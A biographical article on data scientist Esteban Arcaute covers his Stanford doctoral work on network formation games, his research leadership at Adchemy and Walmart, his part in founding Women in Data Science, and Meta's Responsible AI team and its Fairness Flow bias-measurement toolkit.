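# Esteban Arcaute: career from Stanford research to Responsible AI at Meta

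## Education and doctoral research on how networks form, to 2010

Esteban Arcaute is a data scientist who earned a doctorate at Stanford University in 2010. He led research and data science groups at the search company Adchemy and at Walmart, joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2017, and later held senior posts there in Responsible AI. Data science uses statistics and software to draw predictions and decisions from large data sets. A large part of that work is machine learning, which means building programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. University records, academic papers, trade-press reports and an interview cover Arcaute's career to 2017. Information about his years at Meta comes mostly from unsigned profiles on directory sites, which are weaker evidence than the earlier sources.

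### Degrees

The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public database of doctorates, lists Esteban Daniel Arcaute Aizpuru with a 2010 Stanford PhD, a dissertation titled *Dynamics For Network Formation Games*, and Ramesh Johari as adviser. Stanford's library record for the thesis gives the same details. It also shows that Arcaute submitted the thesis to the Institute for Computational and Mathematical Engineering (ICME), with Matthew Jackson and Shie Mannor as further advisers. The library dates publication to 2009 and the degree to 2010, probably because Arcaute filed the thesis some months before Stanford granted the degree.

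There is much less evidence for Arcaute's earlier degrees. The directory site me.sh lists an engineering degree in electrical and computer engineering from what is now CentraleSupélec in France, a master's in applied mathematics from the Université de Metz, and a Stanford master's in the same field as the doctorate. The Org, another directory, mentions "multiple advanced degrees in related fields" and a research assistant post at Stanford, but doesn't name the other schools. Neither site gives a date or a source for any of this, so the account has little support beyond being a plausible route to a Stanford doctorate.

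### The game

The thesis starts from the problem that modern communication networks are so large that central planning is difficult, and the parties who own the pieces look after their own interests. A network formation game is a mathematical model of that situation. Each node represents a player, such as an internet provider, who chooses which others to link with. The analyst compares the network that results from these choices with the one a sensible planner would have built.

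Johari and Mannor were studying network formation before Arcaute joined them. *A contract-based model for directed network formation* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2006) covers one-way links. With Arcaute, they moved to two-way links, and the first results appeared in December 2007 at two conferences held on the same three days. *Network Formation* (Arcaute, Johari and Mannor, 2007) appeared in San Diego, and *Dynamics and stability in network formation games with bilateral contracts* (Arcaute, Dallal and colleagues, 2007) in New Orleans. The journal version is also titled *Network Formation* (Arcaute, Johari and Mannor, 2009).

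In all three, players want to send traffic to one another, and traffic takes the shortest path. A player faces four costs: handling traffic, maintaining links, being cut off from destinations, and payments to other players. Àlvarez and Fernàndez (2012), in *Network Formation*, restated the model in order to extend it. With the letters changed to suit the example below, their formula for the first three costs of player *i* is

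$$C_i = c\,d_i + r_i f_i + D_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of links the player has, and $c$ is the cost of maintaining each one. The traffic passing through the player's node is $f_i$, and $r_i$ is the cost of handling one unit of it. $D_i$ is the penalty for being cut off, which is zero when the player can reach everyone it exchanges traffic with. The player's payoff is the payments it receives, minus the payments it makes, minus $C_i$.

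That formula does not include distance, so players are not penalized when their traffic takes a longer route. The players in the middle are penalized for forwarding it. Most of what follows results from this feature.

A link needs consent from both players, since both have to maintain it. Each player lists whom they would approach and whose approaches they would accept, and a link forms only when one player approaches another who accepts. Either player can later end the link alone. Each contract includes a payment, and a fixed rule called the contracting function sets the amount in place of negotiation.

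Gilles (2019), in *Building social networks under consent*, describes a difficulty that requiring consent creates for the theory. In the simplest such game, due to the economist Roger Myerson, the network with no links is always an equilibrium, because if nobody else is offering a link, no single player can change anything by offering one. In 1996, Matthew Jackson, later one of Arcaute's thesis advisers, and Asher Wolinsky avoided this problem by letting two players change their choices together. Arcaute and the co-authors used a variation on that idea, in which a network is stable if no player gains by deviating alone and no pair can profitably deviate together.

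### Four nodes

In a simplified example of the model, four nodes each send one unit of traffic to every other node, twelve units in all. Each link costs *c* at each end, and forwarding a unit costs *r* each time.

| Network | Links | Upkeep | Forwarding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (one centre, three outer nodes) | 3 | 6*c* | 6*r* | 6*c* + 6*r* |
| Line | 3 | 6*c* | 8*r* | 6*c* + 8*r* |
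| Fully linked | 6 | 12*c* | 0 | 12*c* |

The star always costs less in total than the line, and it costs less than the fully linked network whenever *r* is below *c*. The model needs payments because the player at the centre of the star bears 3*c* + 6*r*, while each outer player bears only *c*. If each outer player paid the centre (*c* + 3*r*)/2, all four would bear the same cost and the total would stay the same.

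In a fully linked network, a player who drops one link saves *c*, still reaches everyone, and leaves the extra forwarding to somebody else. A player who makes a payment on the link has even more reason to drop it. The fully linked network is therefore unstable, even when *r* is above *c* and the four players together would be better off keeping it. The same reasoning applies to any link on a loop, since at least one of the two players it joins would rather drop it. The remaining network connects everyone and contains no loops, which mathematicians call a tree. Àlvarez and Fernàndez proved that when everyone has traffic for everyone, the stable networks are exactly the trees, and they note that the 2007 San Diego paper had an equivalent result.

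But the star and the line are both trees, and stability rules out the fully linked network without distinguishing a good tree from a bad one. With four nodes the difference in cost is only 2*r*, but with many nodes it can be large. In the same everyone-to-everyone setting, Àlvarez and Fernàndez showed that a star costs at most twice as much as the cheapest possible network, while the ratio of the worst stable network's cost to the cheapest network's can grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

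In his thesis, Arcaute Aizpuru argued against static analysis, which only identifies which networks are stable. He found that, for two general classes of costs, the equilibria range from the best reasonable outcome to the worst, so knowing that a network is in equilibrium gives almost no information about its efficiency. In some cases that remained true under a much stricter definition of stability.

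### Letting the network build itself

Arcaute approached this problem by studying how players reach a stable network. In myopic dynamics, players act over a series of rounds, and each makes the move that benefits them most immediately, ignoring later rounds. In the version that Àlvarez and Fernàndez describe, one player is chosen at random each round. That player may end a contract, change the payment on one, propose a new one (which the other side can refuse), or do nothing. The process has converged once no player wants to make another move.

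The main result of the 2009 paper by Arcaute and colleagues is that, under a simple set of assumptions, this short-sighted process reaches a stable network, which in an important special case is a star centred on the player who can route traffic at the lowest cost. The process selects an efficient tree from all those that could have been stable, without a planner. If links cost very little, the fully linked network still has a lower total cost, as in the table, but selfish players won't maintain it. In that case the star is efficient only compared with other stable networks.

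The later extension by Àlvarez and Fernàndez gives an example of such assumptions. They dropped the requirement that everyone send equal traffic to everyone. Instead, they required that the payment for a link not depend on which side proposed it, and that links between players who exchange traffic carry larger payments than links between players who don't. Under those conditions the process always ends in a stable network, though a star is not guaranteed. When all *n* players exchange traffic with one another, this takes on the order of *n*⁴ ln *n* rounds. For arbitrary traffic their bound grows exponentially, so it is of little use for large networks.

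*Local Two-Stage Myopic Dynamics for Network Formation Games* (Arcaute, Johari and Mannor, 2008) began a second line of work that continues through the thesis. Players can form links only within a restricted neighbourhood, which is more realistic for large networks, but the thesis allows a single player to look one step ahead. This helps because dropping any link in a tree cuts the network in two, so a purely short-sighted player who values being connected will hardly ever do it. A player who can foresee the replacement link can make the swap. With this foresight, the process converges with probability one, and the loss of efficiency can stay constant however many nodes there are, or even be zero in some cases.

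*Dynamics in tree formation games* (Arcaute, Dyagilev and colleagues, 2013), published after Arcaute's degree, is the most complete statement of this research. It compares three families of models in which players avoid any link they do not need for connection. The paper's two local procedures reached efficient networks in two of the families and came within a constant factor of efficiency in the third. Under ordinary best-response play, in which each player makes the best immediate move, the loss of efficiency was unbounded in all three.

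### How other researchers took it

The published criticism of the 2008 paper is mild. In *Topologies and Price of Stability of Complex Strategic Networks with Localized Payoffs*, Vallam, Subramanian and colleagues (2012) credit it with using local information and reaching efficient or nearly efficient outcomes. They object that it does not describe the shape of the stable and efficient networks, and that it uses Pareto efficiency, which requires only that nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. This is a weak test because a network can pass it even if its total payoff is far below the maximum. Vallam and colleagues prefer to look for the network with the largest total payoff.

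Both are reasonable things to want from a theory. The first is missing from the 2008 paper, but that is a weak criticism of the work as a whole because the 2009 paper identifies a specific shape, the star, and who is at its centre.

The convergence Arcaute proved depends on his model's particular assumptions and is not a general law of selfish networks. In *On Dynamics in Selfish Network Creation*, Kawald and Lenzner (2012) studied similar games but, unlike Arcaute, included distance costs and no negotiated payments. In one version, both ends must agree to a link and split its cost equally. They found that selfish improving moves can cycle forever, even when every player makes the best move available, and that sharing the cost made matters worse. They do not discuss Arcaute's model, and the two sets of results do not contradict each other because the games differ so much. In Kawald and Lenzner's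 simulations, typical runs settled quickly, and the endless cycles seemed confined to a few contrived cases.

They also note that almost all earlier work on their family of games had looked only at the end states. Gilles, surveying the consent literature in 2019, still described its approach as static, and added that the networks it predicts usually lack the features of large real ones. That second criticism also applies to a star network, which does not resemble the internet. Economists continue to study players with a limited view of the network. In *Bridging Network Gaps Under Limited Perception*, Cabau and Tenev (2026) model agents who judge their own importance from only part of it.

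### Other papers, and the Yahoo question

Two further papers from these years also study what people can do with only local knowledge. In *Deterministic Decentralized Search in Random Graphs* (2008), Arcaute, Chen and five colleagues took up a puzzle from Stanley Milgram's "small world" experiment, the origin of the "six degrees of separation" idea. Short chains of acquaintance connect most people, and the puzzle is how people find them without seeing the whole network. The researchers considered search rules that use no chance and no memory, so each step depends only on the current node and its links. They proved that if any such rule finds its target within a given number of steps on average, a simple one does too. The simple rule ranks the nodes in two orders, never moves backwards in the first, and within that limit moves as far forward as it can in the second. It follows that making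 links more likely never makes a network of this kind harder to search. The researchers could not say whether this also holds for memoryless rules that use chance.

*Social Networks and Stable Matchings in the Job Market* (2009), by Arcaute and Sergei Vassilvitskii, applied the same concern to hiring. The standard theory calls an assignment of workers to firms stable when no worker and firm would both prefer each other to what they have. Arcaute and Vassilvitskii assumed that workers hear of openings only at firms where their friends work. Suppose there are three workers whom all firms rank alike, and three firms, each with one job, that all workers rank alike. The top worker has the top job and knows the other two, who don't know each other. If the weakest worker has the middle job, the middle worker is stuck at the bottom firm. The middle firm would prefer the middle worker, who would also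 prefer that firm but never hears about the job. They called such an outcome locally stable, and showed that there can be exponentially many of these even where the standard theory predicts exactly one outcome. A firm can also lose its whole staff to competitors and close, because nobody is left inside to recommend a newcomer. Other researchers took up the idea. *Socially Stable Matchings* (2013) cites the paper, along with Cheng and McDermid's "Maximum locally stable matchings" (2012).

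When the trade publication MediaPost reported Walmart's purchase of Adchemy, Arcaute's next employer, it wrote that Arcaute "also worked at Yahoo". The job-market paper lists Vassilvitskii under Yahoo and Arcaute under Stanford. The search paper by Arcaute, Chen and colleagues also gives Arcaute's affiliation as Stanford, but a footnote to the name reads "Work performed in part while visiting Yahoo! Research", and four of the other six authors have the same note. A preliminary version appeared in December 2007, so the visit took place during the doctorate. This supports MediaPost's statement, but the only documented connection is a research visit by a graduate student, and neither me.sh nor The Org mentions a job at Yahoo.

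## Search, retail data science and Women in Data Science, 2010 to 2017

After Stanford, Arcaute worked for Adchemy, a software company in Foster City, California. According to me.sh, he rose there from research scientist to head of research, but the site lists no dates, so it isn't clear how soon after his doctorate he started.

### What Adchemy built

Adchemy began in 2004. Its chief executive, Murthy Nukala, came up with the original idea together with Rajeev Motwani, the Stanford professor who had advised Google's founders. The company took a long time to find a use for its technology, as Xconomy's *Adchemy Aims to Overhaul Search Engine Marketing By Killing the Keyword* (2011) recounts. After about three years of working in secret, it tried to help companies find the right audiences for their display ads, with little success. By 2011 it had turned to the ads beside Google's search results.

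To buy those ads from Google, advertisers chose keywords and bid for a position on the results page when somebody searched for them. A small shop could manage this, but a big retailer had to guess the phrases people might use for every product it sold. Nukala told Xconomy that he knew of large retailers with three million products that advertised only 10,000 of them, because working out the keywords was too hard and expensive. Adchemy's software used language processing and machine learning to generate keywords from what the searcher wanted, which the company called an "intent". By Adchemy's own count, an average campaign had about 430 intents, which stood for about 500,000 keywords. These figures indicate how much work the software saved but don't measure whether the ads led to sales.

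By 2014 Adchemy was also working on product search, or finding items in a shop's catalogue. Digital Commerce 360 (2014) gives the example of a shopper looking for a "lightweight laptop". If a shop stocks a 3-pound laptop described as "ultra-thin" and a 6-pound laptop that comes with a lightweight carrying case, a search that only matches keywords finds the heavy laptop and misses the light one. Adchemy wanted the search to return laptops weighing under 4 pounds, whatever words their descriptions used.

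To do this, a program has to recognise "laptop" as a kind of product and "lightweight" as a statement about weight, then turn "lightweight" into a weight limit and check it against the catalogue. The limit depends on the product, since a lightweight sofa still weighs more than 4 pounds, so the program needs general knowledge about products. AdExchanger's *@WalmartLabs Acquires Adchemy For Semantic Search Smarts* quotes Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, who said Adchemy had ended up with "a wicked cool entity graph". An entity graph is a database of things and the relations between them.

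This approach, called semantic search, is now common. Adobe's shop software enables it by default for eligible English catalogues, according to the company's *Semantic search*. Walmart later turned to deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Banerjee (2019), in *Deep Learning for Semantic Search in E-commerce*, lists eleven names for a flash drive and notes that a "saddle" can be for a horse or a bike.

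Arcaute was senior director and head of research at Adchemy. Daily Research News Online's *Walmart Innovation Wing Buys Product Data Firm Adchemy* (2014) describes his team as data scientists, research engineers and data analysts. No source links Arcaute by name to a particular Adchemy product or method, so he should get credit for running the research group but not for inventing the technology.

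### The sale to Walmart

@WalmartLabs, Walmart's three-year-old Silicon Valley technology arm, announced on 6 May 2014 that it had bought Adchemy. Its chief technology officer, Jeremy King, wrote in a blog post that Adchemy was the group's twelfth acquisition and one of the largest by headcount, according to The City Wire's *Wal-Mart acquires Adchemy*. Sixty employees joined, bringing @WalmartLabs to about 2,100. King listed Arcaute and Adchemy's heads of engineering and products among those joining, but Nukala did not join.

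King also wrote that Arcaute had worked at Yahoo, which is probably where MediaPost got the statement. Other outlets strengthened the claim as they repeated it. Digital Commerce 360 called Arcaute a former Yahoo "staffer", and Daily Research News Online called him a "former Yahoo! exec". His research visit as a graduate student doesn't support calling him an executive.

Walmart did not disclose the price. Nukala had told Business Insider that Adchemy was never profitable and had about 30 clients, each spending at least $200,000 a year, which suggests revenue of roughly $6 million. Global Venturing's *Microsoft exits Adchemy in Walmart acquisition* reports that investors had put in more than $117 million, and cites a TechCrunch report that Walmart mostly wanted the staff. A Walmart spokesperson told MediaPost that the company was buying both talent and technology, including semantic search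 and ad targeting tools. Wang also thought Walmart wanted both. Adchemy had too few customers to be worth much to Walmart as a business, and its "smart PhDs who understood semantic search", as Wang put it to AdExchanger, were probably a large part of the attraction.

### Work at @WalmartLabs

me.sh lists two Walmart posts for Arcaute, senior director of search and senior director of machine learning engineering and data science, with no dates for either. The one dated title comes from February 2017, when SiliconANGLE's *Where data science meets commerce* (2017) called him "senior director and head of data science". Another profile, on The Org, has him at Meta from July 2017, so he spent about three years at Walmart.

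The site me.sh offers no evidence for its claim that Arcaute's expertise played "a critical role" in improving Walmart's search. Walmart did publicise a 20 percent increase in search conversion, roughly the share of searches that end in a purchase. But King credited the increase to a search engine built by the team from Kosmix, an earlier acquisition, and was already reporting it when Arcaute arrived.

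The publication index rmarcus.info lists three of Arcaute's papers at SIGMOD, a leading database conference. *Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules* (Suganthan G.C., Sun and colleagues, 2015) examined why companies still relied on hand-written rules when machine learning was available. It found that such rules were very common in systems for classification (for instance, sorting products into categories), information extraction (such as finding the brand in a product description) and entity matching (deciding whether two records describe the same thing). Six of the paper's twelve authors, including Arcaute, worked at @WalmartLabs.

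A made-up example shows why rules can be useful. Walmart's site offered about 6 million products in 2014, by one outside estimate. If a program put 95 percent of them in the right category, 300,000 would still be in the wrong one. Suppose some of these are laptop sleeves listed as laptops. Retraining the program means collecting more examples and checking that the new version doesn't make new mistakes. An analyst could instead write a rule that nothing with "sleeve" in its title is a laptop, and fix the whole group at once. But somebody has to maintain the rules, and thousands of them can start to conflict.

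The other two papers are about entity matching. *Falcon* (2017) covers matching that relies on crowdsourcing, in which many people online each answer small questions. *Deep Learning for Entity Matching* (2018) explores using neural networks for the same task.

### The 2017 interview

Arcaute gave the fullest account of his views from these years in an interview at the second Women in Data Science conference on 3 February 2017. The interviewer was theCUBE, a live-streaming studio owned by SiliconANGLE and a media partner of the conference. The written article mixes quotations with the reporter's paraphrase and contains no figures, so it is good evidence of Arcaute's views but does little to show that they were correct.

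He said many ready-made tools that other companies could use were "just not viable for us" because of Walmart's size. This is plausible, since Walmart had about 245 million shoppers a week in 2014, and in 2019 Banerjee described a search problem with more than 100 million customers, queries and items. But Arcaute didn't name a tool that had failed or say at what point it broke down, and as head of an in-house data science group he had an interest in building things in-house. Walmart also bought a good deal of outside technology in this period, though it did so by acquiring whole companies, including Adchemy.

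Arcaute also wanted merchandising, the side of a retailer that decides what to sell and how to present it, to share its systems with data science so that neither side would build something the other couldn't use. Kelly Thompson, who ran merchandising for Walmart's online business, talked about blending art and science in SiliconANGLE's *Retail giant Walmart invests in technology* (2015). In 2018 Vijay Raghavendra, a senior vice president at Walmart Labs and a co-author of the 2015 rules paper, said that data science there was "not a function that is sitting on the side". Their comments make it fairly clear that this was company policy and not only Arcaute's preference. None of the three compared Walmart with a retailer that kept the two apart, which would be needed to show that the policy worked.

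His most specific claim was that with "a human in the loop", the acceleration of machine learning "is actually measurable". In such a system, a person checks or corrects a program's output and the program learns from the corrections. This can save time if the person looks at the cases where the program is least sure, because the program learns more from those corrections than from more easy examples. If Walmart measured the effect, Arcaute didn't give the result or say what it had compared. The 2015 paper supports the broader point that large industrial systems still depend on human judgement, but it is about hand-written rules, which can correct a program's output without helping the program learn any faster.

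He said that when hiring for his group, he looked for skills in analysis, software engineering and communication. He saw some advantage in the vagueness of the term "data science", because it left room for people with different approaches. He also used hackathons (short, intensive programming events) to spot talent. A year later, Raghavendra described much the same requirements, calling maths and analytics "table stakes", or the minimum a candidate needs.

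Arcaute also argued that a company looking for the best people had to consider women and men equally, and called women in data science "a natural place to start". By then he had been involved with the conference for almost two years.

### How Women in Data Science began

Margot Gerritsen, who directed ICME at the time, said in a radio interview (published with a transcript as Stanford Engineering's *Margot Gerritsen*) that the organisers of a data science conference at Stanford asked her to speak in early 2015, but she couldn't make it. When she later pointed out that all the speakers were men, one of the organisers replied, "But Margot, you couldn't make it." They told her they had looked for other women and couldn't find any.

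Gerritsen wanted what she called "a revenge conference", where outstanding women would talk about their technical work and not about how hard it was to be a woman in the field. That May she had lunch at a campus café with Karen Matthys, her colleague at ICME, and Arcaute, whom she described as a former student. His thesis adviser was Ramesh Johari, so she may have meant a student of the institute. They decided to hold a conference on women in data science, and Gerritsen chose that November for the date.

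She also said that Arcaute "then worked at Facebook", which is almost certainly a mistake. The 2014 reports describe him joining Walmart, the 2015 rules paper lists him at @WalmartLabs, and he was still there in February 2017. Gerritsen was speaking after the fourth conference, by which time he had moved to Facebook, and she probably named his new employer. This small slip gives little reason to doubt the rest of her account.

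In Raghavendra's version, told from Walmart's side in SiliconANGLE's *Walmart presses to hire more women in data sciences* (2018), Arcaute was looking for ways to recruit more women in data science and then contacted Gerritsen. Both accounts could be true, because Arcaute may have come to the lunch with a recruiting problem that Gerritsen's idea would help solve. Walmart was certainly involved early, since WiDS Worldwide's *Evolution of Shopping, Powered by Data Science* (2015) is a recording of Thompson's talk at the first conference. But the article paraphrases Raghavendra and says the contact was about sponsorship "this year", meaning 2018, when Arcaute had already left. Gerritsen's account of how the conference began is better because she was at the lunch and remembered details of it.

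Other accounts leave Arcaute out. SiliconANGLE's *How Stanford is empowering women in the data science field* (2016) credits Matthys and Judy Logan with creating WiDS, but it doesn't mention Gerritsen either, so the omission is weak evidence about Arcaute's role. In Stanford News' *Stanford’s Women in Data Science conference reaches worldwide audience*, Matthys described the conference as "a Stanford-wide initiative from the start", involving the president's office and the statistics department. WiDS recognises Arcaute as a co-founder, and WiDS Worldwide's *Our Community* also lists him on its advisory committee. His part in the founding is therefore well supported, but what he did for the conference after that lunch is much less clear. Gerritsen named Matthys and Logan as her co-directors.

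### From one conference to a worldwide organisation

The first conference, in November 2015, drew 400 people from 80 companies and 30 academic institutions, according to Stanford Engineering's *How data analytics is going to transform all industries*. Tickets sold out within weeks, and both Gerritsen and Stanford News put the live stream audience at about 6,000. The organisers decided to expand through local events run by volunteer "ambassadors" instead of moving to a bigger hall. The second conference, in February 2017, had 78 satellite events in 26 countries. The third had more than 170 regional events in over 50 countries and roughly 100,000 people watching online, according to Stanford News' *Meeting showcases women in data science*.

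WiDS left Stanford in autumn 2023 and became an independent nonprofit that aims for women to make up 30 percent of the field by 2030. Stanford has since started its own event, Women in Data-Driven Discovery, which Stanford News' *Conference highlights innovative work of women in data science* announced for March 2025.

Figures for its present size vary. Stanford Data Science (2024) reported 150,000 participants a year in more than 160 countries. WiDS Worldwide's *Annual Report* page lists over 100,000 participants, 200 events, 1,000 ambassadors and conferences in more than 50 countries. The larger figure includes podcasts, workshops and a data science competition, which may explain the difference. If the conference figures are comparable, the audience grew very quickly in the first three years and has stayed about the same size since.

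## Facebook, Responsible AI and the measurement of fairness, 2017 to 2026

After Walmart, Arcaute moved to Facebook. The Org lists his current title as technical engineering lead for Responsible AI, overseeing its technical direction and research agenda. It lists his earlier posts there as senior director of Responsible AI and senior director of data science and data engineering. The Responsible AI (RAI) team worked on fairness, privacy, robustness, transparency and accountability in the company's AI.

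### Titles without dates

The Org lists July 2017 as the start of his current title. That can't be true, because the same profile lists his other two posts as earlier and Facebook had no Responsible AI team in 2017. July 2017 is more likely the month he joined the company.

Other pages give different titles. The heading of his me.sh profile is "Head of Responsible AI", but the text below it calls him director of Responsible AI and analytics and adds that he directed data science across the Facebook app and related products. WiDS Worldwide, the best of the three sources because he is on its advisory committee, lists him as "Director of Engineering, Responsible AI at Meta". The titles may come from different years, but all three sources describe a senior post in Responsible AI.

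None of these pages gives the date of his move into that field or names a project he led at Facebook. He probably didn't make the move before April 2018, when Facebook started the team's predecessor, but any later year is possible.

### Who led the team

Responsible AI's predecessor was the Society and AI Lab (SAIL). In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, an investigation for MIT Technology Review, Hao (2021) traces SAIL to the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from their Facebook accounts. After the scandal, Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero Candela had built some of the first algorithms Facebook used to target content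 at users. SAIL began with five people and merged with a data privacy team in 2020 to form Responsible AI.

Quiñonero Candela was technical lead for Responsible AI until September 2021, according to MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Perspectives* (2021). Rachad Alao joined in April 2019 and became its engineering director. In March 2021, Facebook's chief technology officer described Alao as leading the company's Responsible AI efforts. The Org's *Cristian Canton* lists Canton as head of engineering for Responsible AI from November 2021. By September 2023 his title was "Head of Responsible AI", according to the slides for a summer school talk, *Responsible AI in the age of GenAI* (Canton, 2023). Isabel Kloumann founded the team's fairness group in 2018, according to PowerToFly's *Diversity reboot*.

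Arcaute's title on me.sh is the same one Canton was using in 2023. They may have held it at different times, or me.sh may have shortened a longer title. Canton's own slides are the stronger evidence, so it is safer to count Arcaute as one of several senior people in Responsible AI than as its head.

### How Fairness Flow works

The team's best-documented product is Fairness Flow, a toolkit Facebook launched internally in 2018 to show engineers how well a model performs for different groups of people. Kloumann brought the first version to SAIL from Facebook's core data science team. The fullest description is Facebook's *How we’re using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021), by Kloumann and Jonathan Tannen. Arcaute held a senior data science post at some point, but no source connects him with the tool, which launched before his first documented Responsible AI post.

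The core of Fairness Flow is a library for the programming language Python. An engineer supplies four things:

- the model's predictions
- the correct answers, or labels
- the group that each example belongs to, such as an age band or gender
- sampling weights, which correct for a sample that contains too much of one kind of content

The engineer also specifies the model type and which metrics to calculate. The tool then calculates them separately for each group and produces a report with the results, their statistical confidence and an explanation of how to read them. It can also store the results so that a team can keep monitoring a model after launch.

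A made-up spam filter shows why the separate calculation is useful. Two groups of users each write 1,000 posts, of which 100 are spam and 900 are harmless.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam caught | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 18 of 900 | 54 of 900 | 72 of 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 92.6% | 94.4% |
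| All posts flagged | 98 | 134 | 232 |

The overall accuracy of 94.4 percent does not show that a harmless post from group B is three times as likely to be flagged as one from group A. The filter also overpredicts spam for group B, flagging 134 posts when only 100 are spam. Fairness Flow checks for systematic overprediction or underprediction for one group, among other things.

It also counts the examples from each group, because small samples can mislead. If each group had written only 50 harmless posts, the same rates would mean one wrong flag for one group and three for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 900 harmless posts from each group, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

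Even a real difference doesn't prove the filter is unfair. Group B may include many small shops whose ordinary advertisements look like spam. Facebook tells its engineers to look for the cause, which may be too little training data for one group or a pattern of behaviour that the model doesn't capture. They can then add more representative data, examine the features the model relies on, or try a simpler or more complex model.

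The verdict also depends on which definition of fairness the team uses. Hao reports that the tool's guidelines offer four, and that definitions of fairness can be incompatible. One of the four requires equal accuracy across groups, which the spam filter fails. Another requires only that accuracy stay above some minimum for every group, and the filter passes if that minimum is 90 percent.

### Checking the human labels

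All of this assumes the labels are right. But many people label the data, and they may hold some groups' posts to stricter standards than others'. A model trained on their decisions would learn the same bias, and testing it against those decisions would not reveal the problem.

Fairness Flow therefore has a separate test for labels with two possible values, such as spam or not spam. It compares the ordinary labellers' decisions with a smaller set from experts or experienced labellers, which it treats as correct. For each group it calculates how often the labellers wrongly flagged a harmless post, how often they missed a bad one, and what share of posts they marked as bad.

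These figures may differ between groups because one group's posts are harder to judge, or because labellers flag that group's posts on weaker evidence. To separate the two causes, Facebook uses signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence.

Under the theory, every post gives the labeller an impression of how much it looks like spam. Spam tends to give a stronger impression than harmless posts do, but the two overlap. The labeller flags any post whose impression is above some threshold. If the overlap is large, the content is hard to label, and no threshold will avoid both missing spam and flagging harmless posts. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

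Facebook's post gives no formulas. In the simplest textbook version, both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and two numbers describe the labeller:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here *H* is the share of spam the labeller catches and *F* is the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged. The function *z* converts each share into a distance along a standard bell curve. *d′* measures how far apart spam and harmless posts seem to the labeller, so a low value means the content is difficult to judge. The threshold is *c*, and a low value means the labeller flags posts readily.

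Suppose that labellers catch 80 percent of the spam from group A and wrongly flag 2 percent of its harmless posts. For group B, they wrongly flag 6 percent of harmless posts. The reason for the higher rate depends on how much of group B's spam they catch.

| | Spam caught | Harmless posts flagged | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 2% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Group B, lower threshold only | 91% | 6% | 2.9 | 0.1 |
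| Group B, harder content only | 63% | 6% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Group B, some of each | 80% | 6% | 2.4 | 0.4 |

If the labellers catch 91 percent of group B's spam, they can tell spam from harmless posts as well as they can for group A, but they flag group B's posts more readily. If they catch 63 percent, they are using the same threshold for both groups but are worse at judging group B's posts. The false positive rate is 6 percent in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

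Clearer instructions might fix an uneven threshold, but they would do little for labellers who can't read group B's dialect. Facebook usually treats a difference in threshold as the sign of a double standard, but says a difference in difficulty can also be evidence of a problem if labellers consistently can't judge one group's content reliably.

### The critics and Facebook's answers

Mike Cook of Queen Mary University of London, one of two outside researchers VentureBeat asked about the post, objected that the tool only checks a model's output against the data that went into it, so bad data would pass. The label test partly addresses this, because it can detect when ordinary labellers depart from the experts, but it can't detect a prejudice that the experts share. Facebook acknowledges in the post that even high-quality labels can contain biases.

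Cook's example was an advertising system that shows technology jobs mainly to men because most of the clicks come from men. He thought Facebook's standards would allow this, since the company had accepted in its post that groups can differ in the underlying data without any bias in the labelling. His reading stretches that passage, which is about labels and not about who sees which advertisement. But he is right that the method is limited, because a model that predicts clicks equally well for men and women can pass every accuracy test and still keep women from seeing the jobs. Facebook was only starting to apply Fairness Flow to its ads system in 2021. By then the US housing department had alleged that the company's algorithms showed housing ads on the basis of inferred traits such as race, and the case was still pending when Hao wrote.

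Os Keyes, of the University of Washington, called the tool "a very standard process". Keyes asked where the experts came from, since labellers in Dubai, Germany and Kosovo might reasonably disagree about what counts as accurate. Keyes also asked whether the tool could handle people who belong to several groups. The post doesn't answer either question. The first is more serious because the label test depends on the experts' answers.

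Keyes and Hao also complained that teams didn't have to use Fairness Flow. Facebook admitted this, saying that it encouraged teams to use the tool where it applied and wanted to require comprehensive fairness assessments eventually, once it had suitable tools and guidelines. Fairness Flow also couldn't analyse every type of model. It worked best for models trained on labelled examples, and the label test needed plenty of expert answers. In the newsroom version of the post, *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone*, Kloumann and Tannen describe it as a diagnostic tool that can't resolve fairness concerns by itself. These answers fairly describe what the software can do, but they don't explain why Facebook left it optional for the models it did support. According to Hao, the company still tied employees' pay incentives to engagement and growth, which gave busy product teams little reason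 to use the tool voluntarily.

Hao's main criticism, published almost three weeks before Facebook's post, was about the problems the team did not work on. SAIL at first considered a wider range of projects, including one to hide extreme comments by default. In August 2018 Donald Trump and other Republicans stepped up their accusations that social media companies were biased against conservatives. On 20 September Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela to discuss bias in AI, which became the team's top priority. The team got more money and staff, but no mandate to change the recommendation systems that spread misinformation. Hao concluded that its work was "essentially irrelevant" to misinformation, extremism and polarization, and that Facebook favoured work on bias because it could help the company avoid regulation that might slow its growth.

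Facebook disputed the motive. A spokesperson told Hao that the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do", and that work on misinformation belonged to the teams with the relevant expertise. Quiñonero Candela said his team could not feasibly study everything. Hao's account of the team's scope is convincing, since he largely conceded it and she found no team with that mandate on Facebook's list of its other initiatives. Her explanation for that scope is less certain because it rests partly on anonymous former employees and partly on the timing of events, though Alao confirmed that the leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the work on bias.

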